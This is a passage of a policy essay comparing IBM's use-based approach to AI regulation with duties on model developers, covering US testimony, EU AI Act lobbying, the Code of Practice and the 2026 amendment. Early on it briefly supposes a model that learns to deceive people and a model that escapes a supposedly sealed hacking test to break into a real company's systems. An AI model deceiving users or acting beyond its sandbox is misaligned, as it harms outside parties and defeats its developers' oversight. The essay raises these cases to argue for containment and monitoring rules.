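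Their other objection, which is harder for IBM to answer, is that a model can acquire dangerous tendencies during training, such as deceiving people. A duty on the customer does little good in that case, because users will usually have little ability to detect these tendencies and may themselves be the ones in danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the company that develops the models. For example, they suggested the law might cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Developers' duties could range from publishing information about risks and safety tests to undergoing inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants. Such rules could address matters that examining a single model or use would not reveal, such as how a company guards its research secrets or monitors the AI it runs internally. They admitted that their approach would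 miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread. They also left room for use-based rules, and their proposal does not cover narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces, for which IBM's approach works much better.

A model could cause harm before it has any customers. For example, a developer might test how well a new model can break into computers, in what the developer believes is a sealed simulation. If a set-up mistake has left the test connected to the internet, the model could enter a real company's systems.

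In this hypothetical case, no bank or hospital is using the model, and the company whose systems it enters has not chosen to deal with AI. IBM could reply that this is also a point where technology meets society, and that laws against computer intrusion already exist. But those laws generally require intent, which is hard to show when a developer believed its test was sealed off. Preventing such an accident requires rules on how developers contain and monitor their models, which a list of high-risk customer uses would not provide.

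Some alternatives to IBM's approach would do no better. A licence required only for release could come too late, and so could Marcus's review before wide deployment. Altman's proposal also covered development, so it might apply, depending on the licence's conditions. Duties on the company itself would be the most direct remedy.

### IBM's position since 2025

IBM was still recommending use-based regulation to Congress in July 2025. David Cox, who runs IBM's research on AI models, told a Senate subcommittee that existing regulators should handle specific uses of AI and that any new duties should fit each organisation's role (Cox, 2025, *Testimony of David Cox*). He said a model that summarises company filings needs different rules from one that trades on its own. He also called slow adoption of AI one of the biggest risks.

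Cox testified in July that companies should be able to find out what data a developer used to train a model. Two months later, in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* (2025), he gave a House subcommittee a nearly identical list of recommendations, but a question about accuracy testing had replaced the one about training data. This may have been ordinary redrafting, since he still complained about secrecy over training data elsewhere in the testimony. IBM already publishes such information about its Granite models, so a disclosure requirement would have done it little harm. Neither version was as firm as Montgomery's 2023 request for a legal duty on developers.

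IBM has been consistent on state laws. Montgomery asked for federal pre-emption in 2023, and in October 2025 Krishna said he was "sorry" Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws and that he wanted federal legislation instead, according to Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025). A single national law would be simpler for a company with customers in every state. But when Axios asked which AI rules the federal government should impose, Krishna pointed to existing laws on mail fraud and consumer protection and named no new requirements. Montgomery had proposed impact assessments and disclosure rules to Congress along with pre-emption. Without requirements like these, blocking state laws would mostly reduce regulation.

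In 2026 Krishna conditionally supported US government reviews of AI models, which is in tension with IBM's older position. The government was examining models from companies such as Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground* reported that he said the reviews would serve everybody well if officials reached a judgement "within a few days or a few weeks", but warned against a "bloated bureaucracy". PYMNTS, a business news site, concluded that he objected to slow reviews and not to the scrutiny itself.

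That amounts to accepting some model-level oversight, because officials who examine a model for security risks assess what it can do before they know all its uses. But it stops short of accepting licences. Krishna did not say whether the government should be able to block a release, and in the same interview he praised banking regulators for regulating uses of AI instead of treating it as a new kind of technology. His timetable would also limit what a review could find. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so officials with only a few days would have to rely heavily on the developer's own results.

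On 2 June 2026, Krishna's *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order* (2026) applauded President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity. Axios covered his support the next day in *IBM CEO backs Trump's narrowed AI executive order* (2026). Later that month, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that a proposed system for vetting AI models had left some others in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation. In November Trump was still warning that robust rules would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

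## The EU AI Act and the duties of model makers

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI mainly by use. It banned a few practices, set strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending, required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot, and left most other AI alone. The draft did not mention general-purpose AI, as Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Minutes from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, show that the Commission saw no need for a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated" (quoted in Schyns, *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, 2023).

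### IBM's response to the draft

IBM welcomed the draft. In its 2021 submission to the Commission, it wrote that it had long called for rules on high-risk uses, "not the AI technology itself", and it supported the proposed bans and the duty to disclose chatbots. It also asked the Commission to make these changes:

- Narrow the definition of an AI system, so that it left out ordinary software such as satellite navigation, and general-purpose tools that customers use to build systems of their own.
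- Treat only some employment software as high-risk, instead of all of it.
- Drop requirements that no company could meet, such as data "free of errors", and judge data by industry standards.
- State that a customer who trains or modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, and that suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data are not providers.
- Let the Commission write its own technical specifications only after it had asked for standards and found them inadequate.
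- Remove regulators' power to demand source code.
- Fix the lack of a single point of contact among national authorities.
- Allow more than 24 months before the rules applied, so that standards would be ready and the bodies that certify AI systems could hire staff.

The exemption for suppliers became the most contentious of these. IBM explained that many of its products, such as Watson Studio, a workspace for data scientists, are general-purpose tools that customers train with their own data. A customer who supplies the data may well be the right one to test it for bias. But IBM's wording put pre-trained models in the same category as software tools. Whoever pre-trains a model has already chosen its data, so the argument for exempting Watson Studio does not apply to a language model.

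### The argument for duties on model makers

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made that exemption much harder to defend. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues, 2023), an April 2023 brief led by the AI Now Institute, argued that developers make choices that later companies cannot undo, such as selecting the training data and designing the model. If the data contain hate speech, stereotypes or people's medical records, the model can reproduce them in any product built on it. A company that buys access to the model usually can't inspect the data or see what the developer failed to test, so it has little chance of finding the cause of a fault.

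Kak and colleagues also warned that developers could use contracts to push liability onto buyers. In late 2022 the Council had proposed some duties for general-purpose AI, but a developer could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it had no good reason to expect misuse. Kak and colleagues compared such disclaimers to online privacy notices, which rarely inform anyone. They feared that smaller companies would be liable for decisions that only the developer controlled.

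Their claim that the harms can only be addressed in the model itself goes too far. A company that builds a product on the model can filter its output, train it further on better data, or have people check important decisions. But the company has to discover the fault first, and it has less information than the developer.

IBM counters, as it did in its comments to NIST, that risk depends on how customers use a model. Its 2021 submission added that roles in the AI market are fluid, since one developer may build a whole system or a customer's staff may assemble it from several suppliers' tools. This is a reason to assign duties carefully, but not to exempt whoever trained the model. Kak and colleagues agreed that deployers should answer for the context in which they use a model, so the disagreement is about whether developers should have duties too.

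Kak and colleagues wanted the law to extend beyond chatbots to any model versatile enough for several high-risk uses, including the more ordinary statistical models that companies rent through cloud services. They mentioned Amazon's and Microsoft's services but not IBM's. Still, a definition that broad would have been much more relevant to IBM's business than the public argument about ChatGPT was.

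### Who lobbied against the model rules

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, published in November 2023, blamed large technology companies for weakening the rules on models. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials had held that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. For the European Parliament, it took the public meeting records collected by the Parltrack project that mentioned AI and sorted them by type of lobbyist. Industry accounted for 185 of 277 meetings.

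These figures, like the group's later count of standards committee members, show access but not influence. The documents the group obtained are more informative. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which is almost IBM's formula. In September Google wrote that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when companies deploy them for high-risk uses.

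Both of the group's 2023 reports centre on Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. IBM is not among the ten most frequent lobbyists of Parliament in the table Schyns published in February. The table, which Google led with 28 meetings, also includes Siemens, Bosch and three civil society groups. IBM's absence is weak evidence that it lobbied little, because most members of Parliament did not have to report their meetings, their assistants never had to, and a company can also lobby through a trade association.

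In September 2022 BSA, IBM's trade association, led ten industry associations in urging EU institutions to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI in the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach and place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI. They also said it would burden open-source developers at every phase of their work, according to Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022).

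IBM was almost certainly a BSA member when the statement came out, because BSA listed it as one both in comments on a March 2022 US government draft and in a November 2022 filing with India's telecoms regulator. BSA's chief executive still listed IBM in testimony to Congress in October 2023 (Espinel, 2023). Weeks earlier, BSA and other associations had again asked the EU not to impose strict requirements on general-purpose systems (Agence Europe, *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements*, 2023).

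IBM's membership does not prove that it drafted or approved either statement, but there is little reason to think it objected, because it had itself asked the Commission to exempt suppliers of pre-trained models. Some smaller companies did object. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign BSA's letter. The alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small companies or start-ups. If the law exempted general-purpose AI, the companies that built on it would have to comply instead.

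European governments had their own reasons to weaken the rules, so American lobbying may not have been decisive. France proposed requirements for general-purpose AI in 2022, when it chaired the Council, but in 2023 it called Parliament's version too strict. By then it had a start-up to protect. Mistral AI had launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million four weeks later, with a former French digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. Germany had a start-up of its own, Aleph Alpha. That November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

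Corporate Europe Observatory, which reported all this, treated the three governments as allies of the American companies. But only governments vote in the Council, so it is at least as plausible that they were the main obstacle. The two explanations, neither of which involves IBM, overlap because Mistral's founders had worked at Meta and Google, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, was one of Mistral's major investors.

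### What the final Act kept and what it added

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 with the use-based tiers that IBM had welcomed. It also contains counterparts to several of IBM's smaller requests. Data for high-risk systems must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and each country must name a single point of contact. A company whose system belongs to a listed area such as employment may also decide that the system poses no significant risk, as long as it documents that judgement and registers the system. Over a hundred civil society groups called this a "dangerous loophole". Regulators can still obtain source code as a last resort, which IBM had wanted to rule out.

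Others wanted the same changes, so none of this shows how much influence IBM had. Uber, for example, also complained to the Commission about treating all employment systems as high-risk.

The Act departs from IBM's 2021 position on models. Since 2 August 2025, companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market have had to document how they trained and tested it, and regulators can ask for this documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). They must also supply information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Act also requires them to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

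Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2024) explains that openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. IBM's open Granite models may qualify for the exemption. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's vetoed bill.

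Whether lobbying weakened these rules depends on which earlier version they are compared with. The Commission's draft contained no such rules, so the companies lost ground relative to it. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have required the developer of any foundation model to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, while the final Act requires something similar only for the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint is fair when the Act is compared with Parliament's position.

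### Example: a bank that screens loan applications

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a tool that a software company built on another developer's language model. The Act treats checking a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use.

IBM's own proposals differ on what the model's developer should do. Its 2020 paper would have had the developer assess risks and test for bias. The 2021 submission, which IBM wrote for this law, would have asked less:

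| Company | Under IBM's 2021 submission | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Not a provider; cooperates with the software company to help it comply | Documents the model, informs companies that build on it, adopts a copyright policy and summarises its training data; assesses and reduces systemic risks if the model has them; agrees in writing what help it will give the software company |
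| Software company | Meets all requirements for high-risk systems, with data checked to industry standards | Manages risks, checks data, keeps technical records, designs the tool for human oversight, tests accuracy and security, and has the tool assessed before sale |
| Bank | Uses the tool as instructed and monitors it; becomes the provider if it trains or modifies a system into a high-risk one | Follows the instructions, assigns competent staff to oversee the tool, monitors it, tells applicants about it, assesses its effect on fundamental rights and explains decisions on request |

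The bank would also become the provider under the Act if it put its own name on the tool or substantially modified it, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. This is close to what IBM had asked for.

The model might have learned from its training data to rate people from certain districts as less reliable. Under IBM's submission, the software company would have to answer for this bias with no right to see how the developer had trained the model, though it could ask for help. Under the Act, it would at least get information about the model's limits and a written agreement on technical help. But the general duties on models do not require the developer to correct the bias, and a biased loan tool at one bank is unlikely to count as a systemic risk. The software company would still have to fix the problem itself or find another model.

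The Act therefore addresses the brief's complaint about access better than its complaint about responsibility. The written agreement could also prove inadequate, because a small software company has little bargaining power against a large developer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) adds that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles allow for, much as IBM warned five years earlier.

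### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties on models are brief, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

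In April 2025, while thirteen experts were still drafting the Code, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued that technology companies had already weakened it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reported that model developers attended special workshops with the drafting chairs. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance and could react to speakers only with emojis. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) also objected that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

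Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft did so. This is the best evidence of the companies' influence, and much stronger than a count of meetings, though it does not prove that their request caused the change. The change also bears on the loan example, because a developer might otherwise have had to look for biased lending across many banks.

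IBM appears in that report only as a business partner of Accenture, which owned one of the consultancies that helped the Commission organise the drafting. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies' conflicts of interest. They did not accuse IBM itself of wrongdoing.

IBM was among the first 26 signatories of the Code, as Kroet reported in August 2025. Meta, which founded the AI Alliance with IBM, is not on the Commission's list, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. By signing, IBM accepted in practice the kind of duty it had tried to exempt pre-trained models from in 2021.

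IBM was already unusually open about its models. In December 2025 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave IBM 95 points out of 100, while the average developer got 40. The index measures disclosure, not safety. IBM's score is evidence against any suggestion that it opposed model rules to hide how it builds its models. The results also weaken the case for voluntary transparency, since few other developers scored close to IBM.

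### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main rules for high-risk uses. The rules for listed uses such as lending will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The duties on models stayed in place, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. For now, the Act does almost the opposite of what IBM recommended. In the loan example, the model's developer already has its main duties, but those of the software company and the bank do not apply yet.

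The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, and lawmakers gave late standards as one of the main reasons. According to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. IBM had predicted this problem in 2021, when it said 24 months would be too short. The high-risk rules for lending will now start 40 months after the Act came into force.

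The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl saw the wider package of changes to EU digital law as largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies. However, the missing standards were a sufficient reason to postpone these particular rules. Companies and consultancies hold most of the seats on the committee that was late with the standards, but that alone does not show they wanted a delay.

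Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the amendment from the other direction. She considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and wrote that the amendment only gave the EU more time. She objects to the use-based part of the Act, which IBM supported in principle, and her objection resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about the Texas bill.

The amendment also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on selling AI systems in the EU that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable safeguards against this. Users break the ban only if they intend to make these images. The law still defines the harm by how AI is used, as IBM prefers, but it requires developers to guard against that use by other people.
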